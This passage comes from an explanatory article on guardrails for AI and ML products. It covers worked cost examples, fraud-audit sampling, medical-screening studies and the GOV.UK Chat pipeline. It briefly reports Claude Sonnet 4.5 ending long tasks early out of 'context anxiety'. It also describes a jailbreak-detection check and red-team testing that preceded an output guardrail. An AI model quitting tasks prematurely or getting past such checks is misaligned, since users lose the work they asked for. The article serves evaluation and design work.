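These invented figures illustrate the choice. A product receives 700 easy requests, on which the model is right 98% of the time, and 300 hard ones, on which it is right 60% of the time. A right answer from the model is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −9. A person always answers correctly, but each of their answers is worth 0.5 after subtracting the cost of their time. An unanswered request is worth 0, so using neither the model nor people scores 0.

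The model's answer is worth an average of 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.8 on an easy request and 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on a hard one. Running the model on every request scores 700 × 0.8 − 300 × 3 = −340. A perfect input guardrail would block all the hard requests and none of the easy ones, and score 700 × 0.8 = 560.

A more realistic guardrail might let through 20% of the hard requests and block 10% of the easy ones. The model then answers 630 easy requests, worth 504, and 60 hard ones, worth −180, for a total of 324. If people answer the 310 blocked requests, that adds 155. A fixed list that covers 400 requests and is right 99.5% of the time gives 398 right answers and 2 wrong ones, for a total of 380.

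The last column of the table shows what happens if a new model is right on 90% of the hard requests and nothing else changes.

| Design | Value, 60% right on hard requests | Value, 90% right on hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model on everything | −340 | 560 |
| Perfect guardrail, blocked requests unanswered | 560 | 560 |
| Imperfect guardrail, blocked requests unanswered | 324 | 504 |
| Imperfect guardrail, people answer blocked requests | 479 | 659 |
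| People on everything | 500 | 500 |
| Fixed list, other requests unanswered | 380 | 380 |
| Fixed list, people answer the other requests | 680 | 680 |

With the old model, using the imperfect guardrail is much better than using the model alone, but worse than having people answer every request, even when people answer the ones it blocks. The 690 answers it lets the model give are worth 0.47 each on average, slightly less than the 0.5 for a person's answer. A team that compared the guardrail only with the unguarded model would not see that having people do all the work is better.

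The best realistic design, a fixed list with people answering the remaining requests, doesn't use the model. It scores 680 but leaves 600 requests for people to answer, while the guardrail leaves 310. If the pharmacy can't hire enough pharmacists to answer 600 requests, it can't use this design.

Combining the designs may be better still. Suppose all 400 requests on the list are easy, and the guarded model tries the other 600 before people do. This combination scores 731 with the new model, which is better than anything in the table, and people have to answer only 270 requests. With the old model it scores 551, which is worse than using the list and people without the model.

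### What decides the choice

The cost of an error matters most. In the example with the old model, excluding the perfect guardrail, running the model on everything is the best design in the table if an error costs less than about 0.6. The imperfect guardrail with people behind it is best between 0.6 and about 3.2, and the fixed list with people behind it is best from there to about 99. Above that, even the list's two mistakes are too many. A guardrail therefore tends to suit errors of moderate cost, high enough to make the guardrail worth the trouble but low enough to tolerate its misses.

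How well the guardrail separates hard requests from easy ones comes next. If it blocks a share *b* of easy requests and lets through a share *h* of hard ones, and people answer whatever it blocks, the total value with the old model is

710 − 210*b* − 1,050*h*.

This is more than the 500 from having people do everything if *b* + 5*h* is less than 1. The guardrail in the table has *b* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.2, which gives 1.1. Cutting *h* to 0.17 would bring this below 1. Each hard request let through lowers the total by 3.5, and each easy one blocked lowers it by 0.3, so this team should tighten its guardrail if it can, even if that means quite a few more false blocks.

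Zellinger and Thomson measure separation without labeling requests as easy or hard, using the covariance between blocking a request and the model being wrong on it. The imperfect guardrail blocks 310 requests, on which the old model would have made about 97 errors. Blocking 310 at random would have prevented about 42. The difference rounds to 56 errors per 1,000 requests, so the covariance is 0.056. A guardrail with a covariance near zero is no better than chance, even if it blocks many requests.

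A guardrail that separates reliable answers from unreliable ones well isn't enough if very few requests pass it. Doku tested a model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways and was right on 35% of them. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the model was right on 93% of the stays it handled, but it handled only 3% of all stays, so staff would still have had to assign the other 97%.

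The value of the fallback can change how the designs rank. If blocking a request annoys the customer enough to be worth −1, the imperfect guardrail scores 14 instead of 324, barely better than having no product. If people become more expensive, so that each of their answers is worth 0.4, having them answer every request scores 400. Having them answer only the requests the guardrail blocks scores 448, so that is now the better design.

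A stronger model is often a worse fallback than its average accuracy suggests, because weak and strong models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) therefore let the early models in a cascade decline a question outright instead of passing it to a stronger model that would probably decline it too. The overall abstention rate rose by 4.1% on average, while costs fell by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%.

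Finally, a guardrail has to bring enough benefit before the model improves to justify the work of building it. The imperfect guardrail on its own adds 664 points per 1,000 requests with the old model but subtracts 56 with the new one, because the new model's answers to hard requests break even and the guardrail still blocks good answers to easy ones. If the guardrail takes six months to build and the new model arrives after seven, the team gets one month's benefit. A guardrail that passes blocked requests to people stays useful for longer, since it still adds 99 points after the upgrade.

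### Running the model silently

All of these calculations need rates that a team can't know in advance. The safest way to estimate them is to run the model beside the existing process without using its results. The pharmacists keep reading every prescription, the model reads the same ones, and the software records both readings and what the guardrail would have done. Researchers have tested chest X-ray software in this way. A few thousand prescriptions would be enough to estimate all the rates in the example, and the trial would require only some computing and time to resolve disagreements. Pharmacists make mistakes too, so a second pharmacist should review the cases where the model and the first pharmacist disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

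A silent run can't show how people will behave once the product is live. Customers may start asking different questions, and reviewers may do worse on the cases they receive, as the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues did when the model deferred to them.

It also works less well when the existing process affects which outcomes anyone can see. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes working for a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. When the model would have refused somebody the company's loan officers had approved, the company could look up whether that person had repaid. But it had no repayment records for applicants the model would have approved and the officers had refused, because it had never lent to them.

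This is the *selective labels* problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court doesn't learn whether a defendant would come back for trial unless the judge releases them.

Without further assumptions, a lender can only calculate a range. Suppose the officers refused 300 of 1,000 applicants and the model would have approved 100 of those 300. Anywhere from none to all of those 100 might have repaid. D'Amour explains how to narrow the range by randomly assigning cases to two groups of officers who, for example, follow different lending rules. The more generous group approves some applicants whom the stricter group would have refused, so the lender can see whether they repay. A person still makes every decision.

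### Comparing designs at random

Once a design looks safe enough to use, the team can compare it with the old process by randomly assigning users to one or the other, as JetBrains did with its code-completion classifiers. Comparing this month with last month would also include the effects of other changes, such as a new supplier or a flu season. Assigning users is usually better than assigning single requests, because someone who gets a bad answer may ask again or give up.

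Such a test needs few requests to detect a large difference. In the example, the guardrail with human backup beats the unguarded model by 819 points per 1,000 requests. About 180 requests in each group would give the team an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. But distinguishing a score of 479 from one of 500 would take about 60,000 requests in the guarded group, because the result depends heavily on a few errors that lose many points. When two designs are that close, the team may as well choose the one that is easier to maintain.

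### Auditing what the guardrail blocks

A live guardrail creates its own selective labels problem, because the team sees outcomes only for the requests the guardrail lets through. In the example with the old model, 94.7% of the admitted answers are right, but the model would have been right on only 69% of the blocked requests. Removing the guardrail would lower accuracy to 86.6% and the total value from 324 to −340. A manager who saw only the 94.7% figure might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the model doesn't need a guardrail.

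*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat published in 2018, discusses a version of this problem with Stripe's early fraud detectors. Manapat describes a model that was trained on nine months of payments and blocks any payment with a fraud score above 50. A year later, the team trains a new model the same way, and it performs much worse. The first model has blocked much of the fraud, so the new training data contains far fewer examples of it. The remaining examples are also unrepresentative because they lean towards the kinds of fraud the old model missed, as Manapat notes elsewhere. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat says this wasn't the main reason for the decline.

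The remedy is to let a random sample of blocked cases through. Manapat works through an example with a million payments:

1. The model scores 900,000 payments at 50 or below, and 10,000 of these turn out to be fraudulent.
2. It scores the other 100,000 above 50. The company blocks 95,000 of them and lets a random 5,000 through.
3. Of those 5,000, 4,000 are fraudulent. Each stands for 20 payments, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 must be fraudulent.

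Therefore, 80% of the payments the model flags are fraudulent, and it catches 80,000 of an estimated 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Someone who looked only at the low-scoring payments would put the fraud rate for all payments at about 1%, when the estimate is 9%. The company can also use the sample to test any number of new models and thresholds on past data, and to train new models by giving each sampled payment a weight of 20.

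A company can learn more from the same number of frauds by letting through more payments with scores near the threshold, where it is least certain, and very few with scores near 100. Each payment then gets a weight of one divided by its chance of being let through. But a payment that had one chance in 10,000 of getting through counts as 10,000 payments, and Manapat's 90-day estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the period. The sampled events also have to be independent. A thief may try the same card ten times in a row, so the company should make one decision for the whole checkout session rather than one for each attempt.

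Many products can check how the model handles blocked requests without releasing its answers. The pharmacy can run the model on a random 5% of blocked requests, withhold the answers from customers, and ask a pharmacist to grade them. In the example, answering a blocked request with the model scores −2.1 on average, so releasing 5% of those answers would lose about 33 points for every 1,000 requests, a tenth of the guarded model's score. A lender or a payments company has less choice, because there is no outcome to observe unless it approves the loan or the payment.

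The pharmacy should also grade a random sample of the delivered answers. Complaints are a poor substitute because a customer who gets a wrong but plausible dose has no reason to complain until the dog is ill.

### When the requests change

The mix of requests can change after the guardrail's threshold is chosen, so rates measured in the spring may be wrong by the autumn. If the share of hard requests rises from 30% to 50%, perhaps because the pharmacy has started selling drugs for exotic pets, the imperfect guardrail's score falls from 324 to 60, or from 479 to 285 with people as backup. Selective risk rises from 5.3% to 8.9%. This happens even though the model is as accurate on each kind of request as before and the guardrail blocks the same share of each.

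In this case the team would get a warning, because the share of blocked requests also rises, from 31% to 45%. Drift is harder to notice when higher confidence no longer means higher accuracy. In Doku's test on film ratings split by date, withholding the 10% of predictions with the least data behind them cut the typical error slightly, from 1.027 stars to 1.021, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035. The blocking rate would still have looked normal, because the team had set it.

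Classifiers that learn from a model's past errors can also become less accurate over time. Doku trained one to predict which film ratings the model would get badly wrong. Its AUC was 0.71 on the ratings it had learned from and 0.62 on later ones. Part of that drop may not be due to time, since classifiers usually do better on their training data. But a product would depend on the classifier's performance on later ratings, and an AUC of 0.62 isn't much better than guessing.

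Slow feedback makes these problems worse. Cardholders can take up to two months to notice and dispute a payment, so the newest data in Manapat's example was already two months old when the model went live. Meanwhile, a team can watch signals that are available sooner, such as the blocking rate, the mix of request types and the number of customers who ask the same question again. These don't measure accuracy, but a sudden change in any of them is a good reason to grade an extra sample of answers that day.

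### After a model upgrade

A better model can turn a useful guardrail into a harmful one, and a team can detect this from the audit sample. Suppose an error does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good. If blocked requests go unanswered, a block is worthwhile only if the model would have been right less than 90% of the time. If a person answers them instead, the threshold formula gives 95%. The old model would have been right on 69% of the blocked requests, so the guardrail was worth having in both cases. The new model would be right on 92%, so a team with no fallback should now remove or loosen the guardrail, while a team with people to answer blocked requests should keep it, though letting more easy requests through might work even better.

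Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) likewise argues that the software around AI agents, including their guardrails, contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks early as it neared what it took to be its limit on text, a weakness Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Summarising the earlier text wasn't enough to fix this, so Anthropic's engineers had the agent start afresh at intervals, with notes from the previous session. These resets add complexity, and a team that copied them for a later model might be addressing a problem that the model doesn't have.

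For a fairly simple retest, the team can keep a set of requests with known answers, including many that the guardrails used to block, and run the new model on them with each guardrail switched on and off. Language models don't give the same answer every time, so the team should measure the pass rate over many runs. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends tracking such rates over time, so that a team can upgrade its model without stopping work for every chance failure. If a guardrail no longer helps enough to justify keeping it, the team can remove it for a small share of users first, then for more if nothing goes wrong, as Google's *Canarying Releases* describes for software changes in general. Removing one guardrail at a time makes it clear which removal caused any new errors.

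A guardrail can become inadequate as a deployment grows, as well as when the model changes. Waymo's fleet grew too large for its system of remote checks at dark traffic lights, and a test in which hundreds of cars requested help at once might have revealed this before December 2025.

Some guardrails are worth keeping even if they almost never stop anything. The pharmacy's check that a dose is within the normal range takes almost no time, blocks very few good answers and needs an update only when the pharmacy adds a drug. If the new model makes a tenfold dosing error once in 100,000 prescriptions, a test on 2,000 prescriptions will probably include no such error, and the check will look useless.

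## Evidence from medical screening

Some of the best evidence on conditional designs comes from medical screening, because doctors can often find out later which patients were ill. Researchers in Thailand, Denmark, Britain and Sweden have studied systems in which software handles some cases, or part of the work on them, and people do the rest.

### Refused photos in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients and 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the photos to a specialist elsewhere, and the result takes up to ten weeks. Google's software can return a result in less than ten minutes. Google trained it on high-quality scans and added an input guardrail that refuses photos below a quality threshold.

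*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how Google's researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months to watch nurses use the system. The system rejected more than a fifth of the photos. Nurses often worked in poor light and scanned dozens of patients an hour, so some photos came out dark or blurred. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a tension between the model's quality thresholds and the photos that a clinic with few resources can produce.

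Refusing a fifth of photos can affect more than a fifth of patients. If each patient has one photo of each eye and the software refuses 20% of photos, between 20% and 36% of patients will have at least one refused, depending on how often both of a patient's photos are refused.

At first, patients whose photos the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photos of eyes they thought looked healthy, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing a photo. With slow internet connections, each photo took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse reported screening only 10 patients in the first two hours of a day.

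Google then changed the fallback so that an eye specialist would review the refused photo alongside the patient's medical records and decide whether the patient needed to travel. Even if the software refused just as many photos, each refusal would now be much less of a burden on the patient.

Clinics can't assume that people are healthy when their photos are too poor to assess. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* includes 3,567 people whose first screening photos were ungradable in this way. At their next screening, 62% had no retinopathy (the eye disease caused by diabetes), 10% had some, and 28% had ungradable photos again. Among those with readable photos at the second screening, about one in seven had the disease, although some may have developed it between screenings. At that rate, referring everyone with ungradable photos would send about six people without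 retinopathy to a specialist for each person with it. People with ungradable photos were also older than the rest, so a strict quality check affects older patients more.

### The study of 7,651 patients

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports how accurate Google's system was at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave its recommendation immediately, and regional retina specialists checked every photo for safety. A separate panel of specialists supplied the reference answers.

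The software identified 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease (its *sensitivity*), and the specialists who checked the photos identified 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without such disease (their *specificity*). Overall accuracy was 94.7% for the software and 93.5% for the specialists, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The clinics referred 2,412 of the 7,651 patients, or 31.5%. This total includes patients with eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable photos, so it doesn't show how often the software rejected a photo. The study also excluded people whose eyes the staff couldn't photograph at all.

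How a study counts ungradable photos can greatly change its results. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, the software rejects the photos of 20, and it identifies the disease in 73 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 91% if the study leaves out those 20 patients, 93% if it counts them as correctly referred, and 73% if it counts them as missed. The 93% figure is fair only if those patients do see a specialist.

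There may not be enough specialists to see every referred patient. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million people. If clinics everywhere referred 31.5% of them, each of the 200 specialists would receive more than 4,000 referrals a year, or about 17 every working day. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, also worry that follow-up care may be unavailable. They describe several advantages of the system as "implied but unproven", including that patients are more likely to attend a referral if they get it on the spot.

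Google has continued the project. In February 2025, it and its partner Perceptra announced plans to offer AI screening to about a million people in Thailand over ten years, according to The Nation Thailand's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025).

### Reporting only the normal chest X-rays

Radiologists spend much of their time on chest X-rays that show nothing wrong. In a conditional design, the software can report the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and pass the rest to a radiologist. A miss is then an abnormal X-ray that the software reports as normal, and a false block is a normal X-ray that it passes to a radiologist.

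Louis Plesner and colleagues in Copenhagen tested Oxipit's ChestLink software on films from 1,529 patients. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, radiologists judged 429 of the films to be normal, and the software confidently labelled 120 of these as normal. It could therefore have reported 28% of the normal films, or 7.8% of all films. Its sensitivity was 99.1%, so it called about 10 of the 1,100 abnormal films normal. Those 10 made up about 8% of the films it would have reported (its selective risk), but Plesner's team found no major mistakes among them.

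*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* describes a follow-up in which Plesner's team tested another company's tool at three thresholds. The team used chest X-rays taken in January 2020 from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Radiologists judged 730 of the X-rays to be normal and 1,231 abnormal. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

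| Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal films reported | Abnormal films missed | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 179 | 1 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 344 | 12 | 18% | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 385 | 25 | 21% | 6.1% |

These are three points on a risk–coverage curve, and the last step adds too much risk for the coverage it gains. Lowering sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% lets the software report 165 more normal films, with 11 more misses. Lowering it further to 98.0% adds only 41 normal films and another 13 misses.

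One of the films showed a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lining of the lung. The radiologist had reported it and sent the patient for a CT scan. The software would have called the film normal at the 98.0% threshold, but not at either of the stricter ones.

The software's rate of critical misses was equal to or lower than that of the original radiology reports, according to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*. But its mistakes were more serious on average, probably because radiologists, unlike the software, have information about why a patient has come in. Plesner concludes that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist before it can report X-rays on its own.

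Plesner's team was also using the tool for a task its makers had not intended. A Dutch study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, shows how researchers can adapt such a tool. The software scored each film from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities, such as fluid around the lungs. The researchers subtracted the highest score from 100 and called the result "normality". A broken rib isn't one of the ten abnormalities, so a film with a broken rib and nothing else wrong could get a high normality score.

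The share of films that software can report also depends on how many of them are abnormal. Almost two thirds were abnormal in the follow-up, compared with 1% to 20% in preventive screening, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. If 10% of films were abnormal and the specificity stayed at 47.1%, the software could report about 42% of all films instead of 18%.

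### Larger tests in British hospitals

AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British team's comparison of ChestLink's results with 82,761 radiology reports. The team used language-processing software to label each report normal or abnormal. ChestLink classified 9,821 films as normal. The reports for 426 of these described an abnormality, and the team judged 15 of the disagreements to be clinically significant, which is 0.15% of the films ChestLink would have reported.

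Two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England, have let software from Behold.ai issue reports on normal chest X-rays. In *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023) studied 4,654 X-rays requested by family doctors. The company had set a threshold for each trust using about 1,000 of that trust's earlier X-rays. For the study, the researchers adjusted these thresholds so that the software would call 20% of the X-rays normal, which came to 930.

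A radiologist then checked each of the 930 films, usually within a day, and found abnormalities in 36, none of them clinically significant. Ten had harmless or old bone abnormalities, and nine were poor-quality images that the study counted as abnormal by definition. Under a definition of "normal" closer to the one doctors use in practice, the same software decisions included 22 errors instead of 36.

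The researchers calculated an error rate of 0.77% by dividing the 36 errors by all 4,654 films. The rate was 3.9% among the films the software classified as normal. The radiologists didn't check the films that the software passed on, so the researchers couldn't calculate the software's sensitivity.

### The 2026 silent trial

In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test at five NHS hospital sites. Over 12 months, a commercial model, Annalise CXR Enterprise, processed 63,083 films from adults in a silent trial, meaning its results didn't affect care. The model classified 50,661 films as abnormal and 12,422 as normal. Measured against the radiologists' reports, its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity was 35%.

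For 94% of the films the model called normal, the report was normal too. That leaves about 750 disagreements, which sounds like 750 missed abnormalities. The failure analysis shows why it isn't:

| Films | Number |
|---|---|
| Model called the film normal | 12,422 |
| Report apparently disagreed | about 750 |
| Software had labelled the report wrongly | 412 |
| Disagreements left after removing those errors | about 340 |
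| Clinically significant misses, according to experts | 31 |

The middle rows are based on the assumption that all 412 labelling errors were among these films. If they were, more than half of the errors that appeared to be the model's were made by the software that labelled the reports. Such software can easily make mistakes, for instance by labelling a report abnormal because the word "pneumonia" appears in "no sign of pneumonia".

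Even when the label is right, a disagreement doesn't prove a miss. The radiologist may have mentioned an old fracture that needs no treatment, or may have been wrong about the film. An expert has to look at the image again to decide, and if doctors disagree about whether there is a faint shadow, it may take a CT scan or a later diagnosis to settle who was right.

Agreement doesn't prove that a film is normal either. In the Danish follow-up, both the radiologist and the software missed one patient's broken rib, and the researchers discovered this only because specialists had reread every film. Storey and colleagues had experts review the disagreements, which would not reveal a tumour that both the model and the radiologist had overlooked. A miss can also look like an agreement if the labelling software marks an abnormal report as normal and the model also calls the film normal. The true number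 of misses could therefore be higher than 31.

Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 misses among all 63,083 films. For a patient whose film the model called normal, the relevant rate is 31 out of the 12,422 such films, which is 0.25% or about one in 400. At that rate, a sample of 930 films would contain no clinically significant miss about one time in ten, so finding none at the two NHS trusts is weaker evidence than it first appears.

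The consequences of a miss also depend on how the hospital uses the result. Storey and colleagues suggest that hospitals could move the films the model classifies as normal to the back of the queue. A radiologist would still read them, so a miss would cause a delay instead of a false all-clear. The benefit would be modest, though, because the model classified 80% of films as abnormal, and all of those would stay at the front.

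### One reader or two for a mammogram

European breast-screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. In a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers used software to decide which mammograms needed a second reading. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the software never cleared a woman by itself.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer assigned 105,934 women at random to standard double reading or to reading with the help of Transpara, a product from ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10:

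1. If the score was between 1 and 7, one radiologist read the mammogram.
2. If it was 8 or 9, one radiologist read it and could then switch on marks that highlighted suspicious areas.
3. If it was 10, two radiologists read it, with the same marks.
4. If it was among the highest 1% of scores, the software also flagged the case, and the radiologists had instructions to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

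If the software failed to give a score, the mammogram got the standard two readings. This safe fallback added very little work because it was used for only 368 women (0.7%).

ScreenPoint had calibrated Transpara to give each score from 1 to 10 to about a tenth of mammograms, but only 7.2% of the women in the trial scored 10. This led to about 1,500 fewer second readings than if 10% had. It may be a small example of how the same threshold can select a different share of cases in a new population.

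The last row of the table comes from the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An *interval cancer* is one that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
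|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

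Removing second readings can't have increased the number of cancers found, so the increase presumably came from the risk scores and the marks. A third group with AI help and two readings for everyone would have shown whether single reading misses any cancers that a second would catch. Without such a group, the trial shows that the combination worked, but not how much each part contributed.

The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women with the highest 1% of scores, even though their instructions were to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Recalling every woman the software flagged would have led to far more false alarms.

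### What the interval cancers show

Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The rate of interval cancers is a better test of whether screening finds the dangerous ones in time. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88.

The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to call the new method *non-inferior*, or not unacceptably worse, if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met this criterion. The interval also includes 1, meaning no change, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant.

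The trial's sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers (338 out of 420 with AI). Every extra cancer found at screening therefore raises the figure, even one that would never have harmed the woman.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and diagnosing those is called overdiagnosis. Reassuringly, the trial found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast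 cancer.

Other screening programmes have used AI differently, so their results are hard to combine with MASAI's. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI with two other prospective studies and gets a 13% increase in detection, with a confidence interval from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. The reviewers advise against using this figure because the three studies tested different uses of AI. One of the other two replaced one of the two radiologists with AI, and the other added AI to a programme where only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

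*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German study in which software tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal in the group where radiologists used AI. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of these for further discussion and eventually found 20 cancers, or about one per 7,700 mammograms tagged normal. Screening would have missed all 20 if the software had cleared those mammograms without a radiologist reading them.

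The software also had a "safety net", which alerted radiologists when they were about to pass a suspicious mammogram as normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of those women had cancer. A second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. The study wasn't randomised, and the way radiologists chose to read cases made the two groups different. The software tagged 59% of mammograms as normal in the AI group and 53% in the other group, so a simple comparison could be misleading.

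### Comparing the strength of the evidence

Each kind of study can answer some questions that the others can't.

| Kind of study | Example | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | Danish chest X-ray studies | Accuracy on past images at any threshold | How people would act on the results |
| Silent trial | Storey and colleagues | Accuracy on current patients and equipment | How people would act on the results |
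| Cohort | Raumviboonsuk and colleagues | Accuracy and referrals in working clinics | Whether patients do better than they would without the software |
| Randomised trial | Hernström and colleagues; Gommers and colleagues | Effects on workload, cancers found and interval cancers | Which part of the design caused them |

Retrospective studies are good for choosing a threshold because researchers can try many on the same images without risk to anyone. A silent trial is a better check on the chosen threshold because it includes the blurred films and unusual patients the hospital actually gets. Neither method would have shown that Thai nurses spent time editing refused photos or that patients had trouble travelling to another clinic, which Google's researchers learned by watching and interviewing people.

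Only the randomised trial could compare what happened to similar patients with and without the software. It needed about 100,000 women, because fewer than 2 in every 1,000 had an interval cancer. A trial designed to detect a difference in deaths would probably have to be larger or last much longer.

Companies were involved in several of these studies. Google built the eye-screening software and, with a Bangkok hospital, funded the study of 7,651 patients. All five researchers in the study at the two NHS trusts had ties to Behold.ai, whose software they were testing. In the Danish follow-up, the tool's maker converted the tool's output into the scores that the researchers used, although the radiologists who judged the films didn't see the results. MASAI's funding came from the Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and the government, with none from companies. The funders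 had no part in the design or analysis. The trial's lead researcher declared past work for Siemens Healthineers and AstraZeneca, neither of which made the software.

Strong evidence also takes years to collect. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara on women who joined from 2021, and the interval-cancer results came out in January 2026. Before using a newer version, a hospital could run it on a few thousand recent mammograms without acting on the results, to check that about the same share get a score of 10 and that the cancers its radiologists found still score highly.

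## Evidence from chatbots that answer the public

Most evidence on public chatbots comes from what their makers publish and what journalists discover, because nobody follows up with people who ask a chatbot about tax or airline fares the way hospitals can with patients. The British government's GOV.UK Chat is unusually well documented because its designers have published many of their decisions as well as their results.

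### How GOV.UK Chat handles a question

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built GOV.UK Chat to answer questions about government services, using only guidance published on GOV.UK. The site has more than 700,000 pages. GDS excludes those that are unsuitable or likely to contain personal data, leaving about 100,000, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 official record from DSIT, the department that includes GDS. The chatbot doesn't use the detailed manuals of HMRC, the tax authority (Tax Adviser, *The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026).

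The DSIT record and GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describe roughly these steps:

1. Ordinary code looks for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user.
2. A language model checks whether the user is attempting a *jailbreak*, which means tricking the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful reply.
3. A language model sorts the question by intent and chooses a response strategy. A greeting, a request for advice and a question about the rules each get different treatment.
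4. Software finds the relevant passages, and the model writes an answer from them. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the model gives a partial answer.
5. Another model call checks the answer. If it passes, the user sees it with links to the pages it came from.

GDS calls only the jailbreak check an input guardrail, but the personal-data rule and the sorting step can also stop a question before the model answers it. The personal-data rule treats any 16 digits in a row as a card number, so it would also reject a question containing a harmless reference number of that length. GDS stores a question only after it passes this rule, which protects privacy but prevents anyone from checking whether questions were wrongly rejected.

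GOV.UK Chat's output guardrail checks for things like personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, last updated in April 2026. DSIT adds that the guardrail filters for advice, tone and quality. A politely worded answer with the wrong tax threshold could pass all of these checks. GDS tests whether answers match their sources during development, but it doesn't describe a live check that compares each claim with the source.

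### One model call or several

GDS decided how to build the output guardrail in July 2024. Colleagues had tried to make the chatbot misbehave, and had found problems that the team didn't think it could fix by rewording the model's instructions. GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024) sets out the options:

| Option | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model call for each rule | Easy to see which rule an answer broke; each rule can use a different model | Slower and more expensive; may exceed the provider's usage limits |
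| One call that covers every rule | Faster and cheaper | Harder to see what went wrong; a long, complex prompt may fail |
| A model fine-tuned on examples | Accurate and tailored to the task | Needs a large training set, retraining and extra running costs |

The team chose a single call to GPT-4o because it had a deadline for a live pilot, and the single call had done well in tests while using less time and money than the alternatives. The team acknowledged that it would not fine-tune a model, so it would have no proper comparison with that option, and that it had yet to investigate how the order of the rules in the prompt affected the results.

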